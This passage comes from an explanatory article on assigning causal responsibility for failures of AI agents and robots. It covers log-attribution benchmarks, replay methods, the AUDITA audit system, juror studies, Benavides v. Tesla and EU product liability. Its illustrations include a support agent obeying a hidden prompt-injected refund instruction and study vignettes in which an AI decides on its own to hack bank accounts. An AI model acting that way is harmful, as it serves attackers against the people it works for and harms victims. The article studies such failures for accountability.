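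These results show that the search works in a simulator, where the equation for the outcome is correct by construction. The researchers did not compare the simulators with real vehicles, so the results do not establish that a real car would do the same. Because the researchers classify crashes by the obstacle involved, an explanation can also count as necessary under their definition even if it only makes the car hit something else.

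### Finding the faulty step in a log

Many AI agents consist of a language model that plans a task, calls tools such as a web browser, and passes work to other agents. Their logs are mostly text and often do not show which step depended on which. *Who&When*, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a program can find the mistake in such a log. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks, each labelled with the agent and the step responsible. The responsible step is the earliest one that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. In the original tests, the best methods used a language model to judge the log, and identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent.

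Later programs do considerably better. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model divides each log into subtasks, draws arrows between the steps, and writes criteria that each subtask should have met. The program then works backwards from the subtasks that failed, ignoring any error that a later step corrected. It found the right agent in about 77 per cent of all logs. It found the right step in 52 per cent of logs from automatically generated agent teams, but in only 29 per cent of those from hand-built teams.

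The logs from hand-built teams average 51.6 steps, against 8.7 for the automatically generated logs. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. Its program, which was given the correct answer to each task, identified the step in up to 53 per cent of the shorter logs and 24 per cent of the longer ones. Without that answer, which an investigator may not have, the program in *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reached at most 69 per cent on the agent and 38 per cent on the step in the automatically generated logs. The researchers tested it on 40 per cent of the logs and used the rest for training and validation.

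Better language models account for some of the progress. *AUDITA* ran the benchmark's original judging methods with a different model, and the best method found the step in 33.7 per cent of cases.

These scores measure agreement with human labels. The benchmark's logs are static, so nobody can correct a step and run the task again to see whether it succeeds. A language model infers the arrows between steps from the text, and predicts from the same text what a correction would have changed. The labels also identify only one responsible agent per log. According to *AUDITA*, in 58.7 per cent of the logs an agent whose role was to check or direct the work stayed silent through the mistake and was not labelled responsible.

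### Running an agent again from one step

If the agent is still available, an investigator can test a step by changing it and letting the agent continue from there. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats the run as a structural causal model. At each step, the agent's instructions and message history determine the probability of each action, the agent takes one, and a tool returns a result. The user chooses a function that scores the final outcome from 0 to 1.

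The investigator can intervene in five ways: let the agent choose its action again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the message history, or switch to another language model. Because the agent may choose differently each time, the program runs many continuations and compares how often they end badly.

Suppose a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose also that the agent would make the wrong decision in 70 per cent of repeated runs. If we let it choose again at each step, the results are:

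| Step the agent repeats | Runs that end in a wrongful refund |
|---|---|
| Looks up the order | 70% |
| Decides to refund | 70% |
| Issues the refund | 100% |
| Writes the confirmation | 100% |

Looking up the order seems to matter as much as the decision, but only because repeating the lookup also repeats the decision that follows it. Shah therefore selects the *latest* step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference. Here that step is the decision, not the tool call that carried it out. The investigator could also test whether the message caused the decision by deleting the hidden instruction and running the agent again.

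*Who&When* uses the opposite rule and labels the *earliest* step whose correction would have made the task succeed. If one agent makes a mistake and another has a fair chance of catching it but does not, the benchmark labels the mistake, while Shah's rule may select the failed check. Both can be but-for causes, so neither rule identifies the only cause. Shah's rule is more useful for finding the last chance to prevent a harm.

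Having the agent choose again introduces new randomness, so it cannot establish what would have happened on the original occasion. Shah notes that keeping the same random numbers is hard once the agent's later messages diverge from those in the original run.

Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together, so the program also calculates Shapley values. Shah checked them on an artificial model in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each step goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when repeated. Repeating both leaves a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of failure, so the two mistakes together account for the other 0.91, or 0.455 each. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about 0 for an irrelevant third step. This is good evidence that the calculation is correct, but Shah validated it only on artificial models with known causes. The demonstrations also used mock tools,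 because repeating a real refund would send real money.

### Repairing one step

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, ask whether a small correction to one step would have made a failed task succeed. Their program works as follows:

1. Record the agent's run as a list of steps, such as a piece of reasoning or a tool call, and note which earlier steps each one used.
2. For each step before the last, ask a language model for three slightly edited corrections.
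3. Substitute each correction, and run or predict the steps that follow.
4. Mark the step as causally responsible if any of the corrections leads to success.
5. Keep the successful correction that changes the fewest words.

Two further language-model critics then review the result. Across four sets of tasks, the program repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 per cent:

| Task | Failed runs | Repaired |
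|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 330 | 173 (52.4%) |
| Python programming | 488 | 201 (41.2%) |
| Difficult web questions | 146 | 32 (21.9%) |
| Medical web browsing | 335 | 149 (44.5%) |

The programming results are the most reliable because the researchers ran the corrected code against tests. For web questions and medical browsing, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. After checking 30 repairs of each kind by hand, the researchers lowered the repair rates to 19.9 per cent for web questions and 38.4 per cent for medical browsing. The program also included the correct answer in its request for a correction, with an instruction not to use it directly. Leaving the answer out lowered the repair rates by 21 percentage points on the web questions and 6 on the medical ones, so some of those repairs probably depended on it.

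The logging format lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems. An agent that had to write its work as separate labelled steps got 75.0 per cent right, compared with 88.1 per cent for one that reasoned freely. Repairs raised the first agent's score to 88.1 per cent, but many of the failures they corrected might not have happened without the logging format.

A successful repair also does not prove that the original step was a mistake. If an agent reads a false figure on a website and reasons correctly from it, a language model could replace the reasoning with a statement of the true figure, and the task would succeed. Choosing the smallest edit makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. Shah's method avoids this by letting the same agent choose again from the same information, which tests more fairly what that agent could have done.

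Xia and colleagues further object that in replays of systems with several agents, changing one step often changes the later messages, tool results and division of work. Different versions of the change can therefore lead to different conclusions about the cause, so an investigator should try several corrections and report how often each one changes the outcome.

### A signed record of who told whom to do what

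A company accused of causing an accident may dispute the log. *AUDITA* describes a system that combines causal analysis with a record that is hard to falsify. The record is designed for teams of robots, AI agents and human supervisors.

Every message has five parts: its author, its content, references to the earlier messages that prompted it, its intended effect, and a digital signature. At regular intervals, the system publishes a short code calculated from all the messages. If somebody later alters or deletes one, the record no longer matches the code. The references provide the arrows of the causal graph. By citing a message, an agent states that it acted because of that message, so nobody has to infer the connection from the text.

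Before an accident, the operators register each agent's duties. A supervisor might have to send a halt within a set time after a sensor detects a person. After an accident, the system proceeds as follows:

1. The investigator defines the harm, for example a robot coming within half a metre of a person.
2. The system follows the references back from the harm and creates a variable for each message that it finds. It adds an absence variable for each required message that nobody sent.
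3. It discards any command whose effect never reached the harm.
4. It applies Halpern's 2015 test to the remaining variables and calculates degrees of responsibility.
5. It runs the episode again without each proposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount. For a missing halt, it inserts the halt that the supervisor's own rules required.

The rerun is exact only if the operators have kept the same software, language model and random numbers, and run one replay at a time on an otherwise idle computer. For a commercial model that runs on another company's servers, the system has to repeat the episode many times and report a statistical estimate.

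The verdict follows the structure of negligence law. It states each agent's duty, whether the agent breached it, whether the agent's conduct was a cause of the harm, and how serious the harm was. The system finds an agent *culpable* only if it breached a duty and was a cause. A robot that contributed to harm by following a reasonable order may therefore not be culpable, nor is an agent that skipped a safety check if skipping it did not contribute to the harm.

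If messages are missing, the system reports a range for each degree of responsibility. Suppose two commands were each enough to cause an accident, so each has a degree of 1/2, and somebody deletes one of them. The remaining command might have been the only cause, so the system reports its degree as 1/2 to 1. In tests with 450 deletions, the range always contained the correct degree. Forged messages had no effect on the verdict because they failed the signature check.

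### How accurate AUDITA is

*AUDITA* reports two sets of tests. In one, a team of language-model agents solved school mathematics problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers planted faults in the runs and compared the degrees of responsibility each method assigned with the correct ones. The *responsibility error* is the sum of the differences. For example, if two agents should each have a degree of 1/2 and a method gives both 0, the error is 1.

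| Method | Average responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| AUDITA without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| AUDITA, given the correct answers | 0.170 |
| AUDITA, not given the correct answers | 0.159 |

The version without the correct answers did slightly better because a solver can follow all its duties and still get a problem wrong. The version given the answers counts this as a breach, but the researchers' own grading does not. The difference between 0.159 and 0.170 is well within the variation between sets of runs, so it matters less than the fact that the system works without an answer key.

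The comparison favours AUDITA because the researchers defined the correct degrees of responsibility using the same kinds of duties that AUDITA checks. Without duties, the system did no better than changing one step at a time. Shapley values were more accurate than AUDITA when the agents used the smallest of the three language models tested, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111.

Nearly all the failures had joint causes. The paper reports a share of 95 to 98 per cent, although its counts for the three sets of runs (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) come to 98, 91 and 95 per cent. Typically, a solver made an error and the aggregator failed to perform a duty that would have stopped it. A method that must name one culprit cannot describe such a failure correctly. But the figure comes from one team design in which the aggregator had that duty, so it does not show how common joint causes are in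 AI failures generally.

The other tests used CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated robot accidents that the same researchers created. AUDITA's responsibility error was 0 on every type of accident. The correct degrees of responsibility came from a separately written program that applied the same definitions, so the result shows that the researchers implemented their definitions correctly but not that the definitions are right.

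Other methods' mistakes on CulpaBench are more informative. In 300 accidents that no agent had caused, language-model judges blamed somebody every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "NONE". In 74 other accidents, a robot hit a worker during maintenance because a supervisor had not sent the required halt command. Changing one step at a time always led to blaming the robot's controller, the only agent that had acted. Judges blamed an innocent agent in 67 to 100 per cent of runs unless the researchers listed the supervisor as a candidate.

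The researchers based the accident types on 42 public records of robot accidents. Omitted safeguards were common in those records, but none of the accidents was overdetermined. The researchers included overdetermination anyway because it matters in law and in theories of causation. An average score across the types therefore does not show how often a method would be right about real accidents.

Another test kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty. The degrees of responsibility did not change, but who was found culpable changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. Whoever chooses the duties therefore has a large influence on the verdict, however secure the record is. The parties should agree on the duties before an accident, and the verdict should include the standard used.

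### What AUDITA cannot do

All of these tests took place in software. *AUDITA* includes no test on physical robots or on a company's working system. It covers only harms that happen at a definite moment, which excludes gradual damage such as a worker's hearing loss from months of noise.

The system has no advantage on logs that cannot be replayed. On *Who&When*, a reduced version that reads only the text found the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, while language-model judges using the same model scored between 41 and 51 per cent. Most existing logs cannot be replayed, so a company would have to install the system before an accident to benefit from it.

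When the researchers moved 31 per cent of the coordination between agents outside the record, 0.157 of the responsibility disappeared from the results. The system did not transfer it to other agents, but an agent that appears from the record to have no responsibility may still have contributed.

A dishonest participant can also make an innocent one a genuine cause of the harm without falsifying any message, and signatures cannot prevent this. The innocent participant will have a high degree of responsibility, but the system will not find it culpable unless its own messages show a breach of duty. Dividing compensation by degree of responsibility alone would remove this protection.

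Keeping the record is cheap, at about 118 kilobytes per incident. The causal analysis is expensive because the system checks combinations of causes, and each additional candidate roughly doubles the time:

| Candidate causes | Time per query |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 seconds |
| 8 | 0.92 seconds |
| 12 | 15 seconds |
| 14 | 62 seconds |

At that rate, 20 candidates would take over an hour and 30 would take about 47 days. A busy warehouse could easily produce 30 relevant commands in the minutes before an accident. An investigator would then have to exclude most of them before the exact calculation, and any cause excluded by mistake would be missing from the verdict.

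## Do people and courts assign responsibility the way the models do?

Testing *AUDITA* on simulated robot accidents cannot show whether a jury would agree with its findings. Psychologists have compared formal measures of responsibility with ordinary people's judgements, and courts were dividing fault among several parties long before structural equations existed.

### Being decisive and being needed

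Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1 for an event that decided the outcome, and decreases with the number of other changes needed to make the event decisive. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) tested whether people's ratings of responsibility follow this pattern.

Forty participants recruited online judged contestants in an imaginary game show. Each contestant had to click on a moving dot a set number of times. In some challenges the team won if any one player succeeded, and in others every player had to succeed. Some challenges combined the two rules. Participants first rated how critical one player, A, was to the team's result. They then saw how each player had done and rated A's responsibility from 0 to 100.

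The ratings rose as A came closer to being decisive. In four cases with the same rules, A's average rating was 48 when two other players' results would have had to change for A to be decisive, 58 when one would, and 82 and 90 in the two cases where A was already decisive.

But players with the same degree of responsibility could get very different ratings. In two cases where A's degree was 1/2, A's average rating was 66 when the team could not have won without A, and 25 when A was one of three players of whom just one had to succeed. Lagnado and colleagues explain the difference by *criticality*, which is how important a player seems before anyone has acted. Their simplest formula gives a criticality of 1 to a player the team cannot do without, and 1/n to each of n players when any one of them would be enough. The degree of responsibility alone had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings,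 where 1 is a perfect match. Adding criticality raised it to 0.90.

Criticality could even reverse the model's ranking of two cases. When all four players failed, A's degree of responsibility was 1/4 in a challenge that needed all four to succeed, because A's success would have changed the outcome only if the other three had also succeeded. It was 1 in a challenge that needed only one success. Participants nevertheless held A more responsible in the challenge that needed all four.

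In the factory example, a supervisor and 99 other people could each have halted the robot arm. Every omission has a degree of responsibility of 1, but each person's criticality is only 1/100. Lagnado and colleagues make the same point about bystanders at an attack, who feel less responsible when others could also help. But criticality lowers the supervisor's rating as much as the accountant's, so distinguishing her from the others requires considering her duty.

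The blame people assign to one player also depends on which other players failed, not only on how many. In an earlier experiment that Lagnado and colleagues describe, a team needed C, D and at least one of A and B to succeed. Three players, including A, failed each time, so equal sharing would give A the same blame whoever succeeded. Participants blamed A less when B succeeded, because A's success was no longer needed. They blamed A more when C succeeded, because A's failure was closer to being decisive. The degree of responsibility predicts both results. These experiments used games with clear rules and players who all had the same knowledge and aims, so they are the easiest cases for a formal account.

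### A commuter and her AI driver

People who share control of a car with an AI system may know things that it does not, and one party's choice affects what the other can do next. *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024) reports a study of how people judge a commuter, Jane, and her AI driving assistant, who have limited time to cross a grid of streets to her workplace. Jane knows which roads are closed and the assistant knows where traffic is heavy, but neither knows about accidents. During the trip, the assistant asks Jane which of them should drive the rest of the way. Fifty participants watched 16 trips, all of which ended too late, and rated how responsible Jane and the assistant were on a scale from 0 to 100.

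In each pair of trips, Jane made the same decision and the car took the same route, but a small difference in traffic meant that the opposite decision would have got her to work on time in only one of them. Anyone applying the but-for test should have rated Jane's responsibility much higher for that trip. The average difference was only 6.5 points (95 per cent interval −0.8 to 13.8), so there may have been no effect.

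Tsirtsis and colleagues did better by combining the chance that the opposite decision would have succeeded with how likely Jane was to make the decision she made, given what she knew. A surprising choice counted against her. Their model's predictions correlated at 0.83 with Jane's average rating on each trip, against 0.38 for a rule that counted only how long she drove. For the assistant, counting how long it drove worked better, with a correlation of 0.96 against 0.64 for a model that included what would have happened without the assistant.

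Participants seem to have judged Jane partly by what she could have decided, and the assistant mostly by how much of the driving it did. That describes the average ratings, but individual participants differed a lot. When the researchers fitted each participant's ratings of Jane separately, the rule about driving time fit best of the six models for 21 of the 50 people, and the full model fit best for only three.

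### Who chose the crime

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much of a harmful plan came from a human and how much from an AI system. In their stories, one of the two hacks hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with the other. They ran five experiments with between 50 and about 160 British and American participants each. Participants rated on separate scales from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the losses:

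| Story | Human | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | – |
| User asks for money; the AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | – |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | – |
| AI tells a man to hack the bank, and he does | 84 | 56 | – |
| AI asks a man for money; he decides to hack | 93 | 27 | – |
| User tells the AI to hack; its developer knew it could help attack banks | 86 | 54 | 78 |
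| User asks for money; the AI decides to hack; its developer skipped security tests | 38 | 73 | 82 |

In a structural model, the stories without a developer all have the same causal chain, from the exchange to the hack to the losses. If nothing else would have set off the hack, each step is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. Participants gave the higher rating to whichever party chose the crime. When one party ordered the crime and the other obeyed, they rated the human higher, whether the human gave the order or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system as less free to refuse. Beckers counts an agent that obeys a harmful order as a cause, and participants broadly agreed, but they rated an obedient machine 62 and an obedient man 84.

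Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party. In the story where the user ordered the hack and the developer had ignored a warning, their average estimates were 59 out of 100 without the user, 29 without the developer and 24 without the AI system. By these estimates the user made the least difference, yet participants rated him the biggest cause, so they were evidently using "cause" to mean something closer to blame.

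Adding the developer lowered the rating from 51 to 38 for the user who had only asked for money, although the new story also mentioned that he had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The AI system's rating did not change significantly. This is some evidence against the fear that an autonomous system leaves people with no human to hold responsible, since participants readily assigned responsibility to the company that had made it.

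In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Participants rated the user 25 for asking for money, compared with 51 when the AI was a single system. The user's conduct was the same in both cases, and adding a step to a causal chain does not stop the first step from being a but-for cause. Presenting a product as a collection of components might therefore affect how people judge the company's customers. The comparison is between different groups of participants who read about one kind of crime, so it needs repeating with other harms.

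### Dividing 100 per cent

Jurors often have to assign percentages of fault, so a larger share for one party means a smaller share for the others. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases each. The cases involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business files. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had contributed to the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and could have prevented it. They then divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the user and the AI system.

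Nguyen and colleagues used the answers to rank the parties. Among parties who had contributed unintentionally, those with both an obligation and the ability to prevent the harm ranked highest, followed by those with only one of these, then those with neither. When participants divided fault among only the humans and companies, the higher-ranked party got at least as much fault in 84.0 per cent of pairs, against 57.6 per cent when the shares were shuffled at random. Parties with identical answers should have got similar shares, but their shares were within 10 percentage points of each other in only 37.3 per cent of pairs, against 26.9 per cent at random. A rule that required both the right order and near-equality held in about 45 per cent of cases, and it held in about 78 per cent without the near-equality requirement.

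Causation, duty and ability are therefore a good guide to which party gets more fault, but not to how much more. The Shapley value always gives equal shares to parties who make the same difference, whereas these participants usually gave them unequal shares.

About 36 per cent of participants gave some fault to the AI system in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. One participant had assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Moving the AI's share to the deployer would have raised the deployer's share to 55 per cent. The participant instead assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the deployer and 45 to the user, which lowered the deployer's share by 10 percentage points.

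In 73 per cent of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with more fault than before. Much of this increase came from scaling up everyone's share proportionally, but in 27 per cent, the victim or the user got more than that. In a real trial, that would reduce the victim's compensation or move part of the debt to a user who may be unable to pay it.

The experiment also tested legal rules under which one percentage point of fault can change who pays. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault recovers nothing. Other rules bar recovery when the victim's fault reaches 50 per cent. Joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect everything from one defendant, may apply to any defendant at fault or only to one with at least 51 per cent of the fault. Participants learned one of these rules and used a calculator that converted the percentages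 they assigned into dollars.

These participants rarely changed their verdict enough to cross the relevant threshold. They did so in 10 of 258 cases, or 3.9 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent among participants who had learned only rules without thresholds. No single rule had a statistically significant effect, though all four together raised the share of verdicts on the victim's side of the threshold by an estimated 3.9 percentage points. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to avoid the bar, and others justified their new figures with facts that were not in the story. The test was weak for contributory negligence, because only 23 per cent of the starting verdicts were in the range where participants had a reason to adjust them.

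### What a claimant has to prove

Nguyen and colleagues summarise American negligence law as generally requiring duty, breach, damage, factual causation and a legally sufficient connection to the injury. Of these, a structural causal model mostly concerns factual causation.

Courts treat duty and breach as separate questions. A passer-by who sees a delivery robot rolling towards a child usually has no legal duty to stop it, even if they easily could. The robot's supervisor does have a duty, but breaches it only by taking less care than a reasonable supervisor would.

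The breach also determines which counterfactual the court should consider. Suppose a robot is allowed to travel at up to 6 kilometres an hour, its operator sets it to 8, and it hits a child who runs out from behind a van. If the robot would have hit her just as hard at 6, the speeding did not cause the injury, even though she would not have been hurt if the operator had kept the robot at home. A modeller testing whether the breach was a cause should therefore set the speed to 6, not 0.

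Courts encountered the but-for test's problem with overdetermination early. In a 1920 Minnesota case, *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a fire allegedly caused by the railway merged with another and burned the claimant's property. The court allowed liability if the railway's fire was a substantial element in the damage. "Substantial" is vague, so legal scholars looked for a more exact test. Wright proposed the NESS test in 1985, building on Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959).

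The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, likewise treats each act as a factual cause when several acts would each have been enough to cause the harm alone. This is closer to NESS than to Halpern's 2015 definition, which makes such acts a joint cause. The practical difference is small if the court treats every part of a joint cause as having contributed to the harm.

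Factual causes go back indefinitely, so courts also limit which of them can lead to liability. American lawyers call this limit *proximate cause*, although closeness in time or space does not decide it. Many courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, and the *Restatement* asks whether it came from the risks that made the conduct careless. Suppose a company carelessly leaves a robot blocking a pavement. A woman crosses to the other side, and a loose roof tile falls on her. The robot was a but-for cause of her injury, but the risk of falling tiles is not what made blocking the pavement careless, so the company is not liable. If she instead steps into the road to get round the robot and a car hits her, the company may well be liable, because that risk is what made blocking the pavement careless.

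The driver's conduct in that example is an *intervening act*, meaning a later act that also contributes to the harm. Courts traditionally held that a later person's free and deliberate wrongdoing breaks the chain of causation, but it may not if the defendant should have guarded against that wrongdoing. For example, a manufacturer that protects its robots with an obvious password can hardly avoid responsibility by blaming a hacker. The structural equations don't show whether an intervening act breaks the chain, because the models of the falling tile and the car have the same form.

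An AI system's own decision is hard to fit into this scheme, because the system is not a legal person whose wrongdoing could replace someone else's. Carro and Lagnado's participants still treated the decision somewhat like an intervening act. Their rating of the user fell from 82 to 51 when the AI, rather than the user, decided to hack the bank.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

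In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news article about the appeal. The jury assigned the other 67 per cent to McGee, who had already settled with the claimants. It put the losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

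Causation alone does not explain this split, as a simple model shows. Let W be 1 if McGee watches the road and brakes in time. Let R be 1 if Tesla designs Autopilot so that it would have prevented the crash, for example by refusing to operate on that kind of road. Then the collision is H = ¬(W ∨ R), and W and R were both 0. Each failure is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2. To reach 67% and 33%, jurors also had to judge how badly each party had behaved.

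Tesla disputed the equation itself. It said that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and that no car could have prevented the crash. If that is right, H = ¬W and Tesla's design was not a cause. To hold Tesla liable, the jury had to reject this argument.

The background to the trial also included Tesla's advertising, which a model of the last few seconds would leave out. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the judge's pre-trial opinion mentioned a 2016 Tesla video with a caption describing the person in the driver's seat as "only there for legal reasons". If such advertising made drivers less attentive, the model needs an arrow from Tesla's conduct to W, and McGee's inattention is partly an effect of that conduct.

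Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) opposes a duty for carmakers to adopt non-standard features. This argument about duty would apply even if such a feature would have saved Benavides. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis and stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

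The fault split could also affect the punitive damages. The attorneys general want the court to apply a Florida limit of three times the compensatory damages. If the court calculates the limit from the 33 per cent share that the jury assigned to Tesla, the limit would be about $128 million, and the $200 million award would fall by about $72 million. The victims' whole loss would give a limit of about $387 million, which is above the award.

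### When nobody can build a reliable model

A claimant injured by a learning system may have no access to its code, its logs or a simulator. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, addresses this problem through rules of evidence. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable without being careless. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage.

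Several rules make this easier:

- If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it.
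- If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both were *likely*. The court must then presume whatever the claimant could not prove.

The directive's recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology and mention causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

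In the earlier delivery robot example, crash rates at high and low speed left it uncertain whether going slowly would have prevented one particular crash. A claimant who had shown that the robot's speed setting was a defect would not have to settle that question. Collisions are typical of excessive speed, so the court would presume that the defect caused the crash, and the manufacturer would have to show that a slower robot would have crashed too. The manufacturer might be able to show this by replaying its logs, but if it had kept none, it would have little evidence to disclose or to use in its defense.

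A presumption determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but it does not establish what caused the crash, so an engineer deciding what to repair should not treat the presumed link as a known equation. It also does not divide responsibility into shares. Where several companies are liable under the directive, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim because a third party also contributed. In a crash like McGee's, with a defective car, the victims could therefore recover all their compensation from the manufacturer, whereas Tesla owed only 33 per cent in Florida. The manufacturer and driver would have to resolve their shares in a later dispute.

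### What a mismatch shows

Formal definitions, ordinary judgements and courts agree most about simple overdetermination. An act counts as contributing to a harm under all three even if another act would have been enough, and both the formal degree of responsibility and people's ratings fall as the number of such acts grows. The three differ most over distant causes and over people who could have prevented a harm but had no special reason to.

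Researchers use intuitions about simple stories to choose between definitions, so they cannot dismiss every disagreement as human error. Halpern accepted the case of the bodyguard's antidote as a problem for his own definition. When a definition claims to capture the ordinary idea of a cause, it is good evidence against the definition if nearly everyone understands a case the same way and rejects its verdict. Lagnado and colleagues note that this method is limited because the stories cover only a small part of the possible causal structures.

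People may also reject a verdict because they have a different causal model in mind. Lagnado and colleagues point out that two readers of the same story can legitimately disagree about responsibility if they fill in its gaps differently. A juror who believed that McGee's foot on the accelerator made Autopilot irrelevant would clear Tesla under any of the definitions. Experimenters should therefore ask participants what they think would have happened otherwise, as Carro and Lagnado did, before concluding that a definition has failed.

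When people's judgements differ from a model's, the people are sometimes wrong. Describing an AI system as two components should not halve a user's responsibility, and a victim should not lose compensation because the AI system cannot be sued. If people would withdraw a judgement after seeing both versions of the story side by side, a court has no reason to copy it. A formal model helps with this check by showing whether the versions differ in any relevant way.

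The harder disagreements are about duty, knowledge and intention, which people and courts consider but the equations alone omit. One response is to build them into the definition of a cause, as Halpern and Hitchcock do when they rank worlds by how normal they are. This brings the verdicts closer to ordinary speech. But if a supervisor's omission counts as a cause only because she had a duty to act, a court's finding of causation already includes part of the finding of fault and cannot serve as separate evidence for it. An accident investigator does better to keep the causal question narrow and add the other conditions afterwards, so that the parties can dispute them one at a time. A lawyer trying to predict a jury's verdict, however, needs a model that matches how jurors decide, so any consistent mismatch is a fault in the model.
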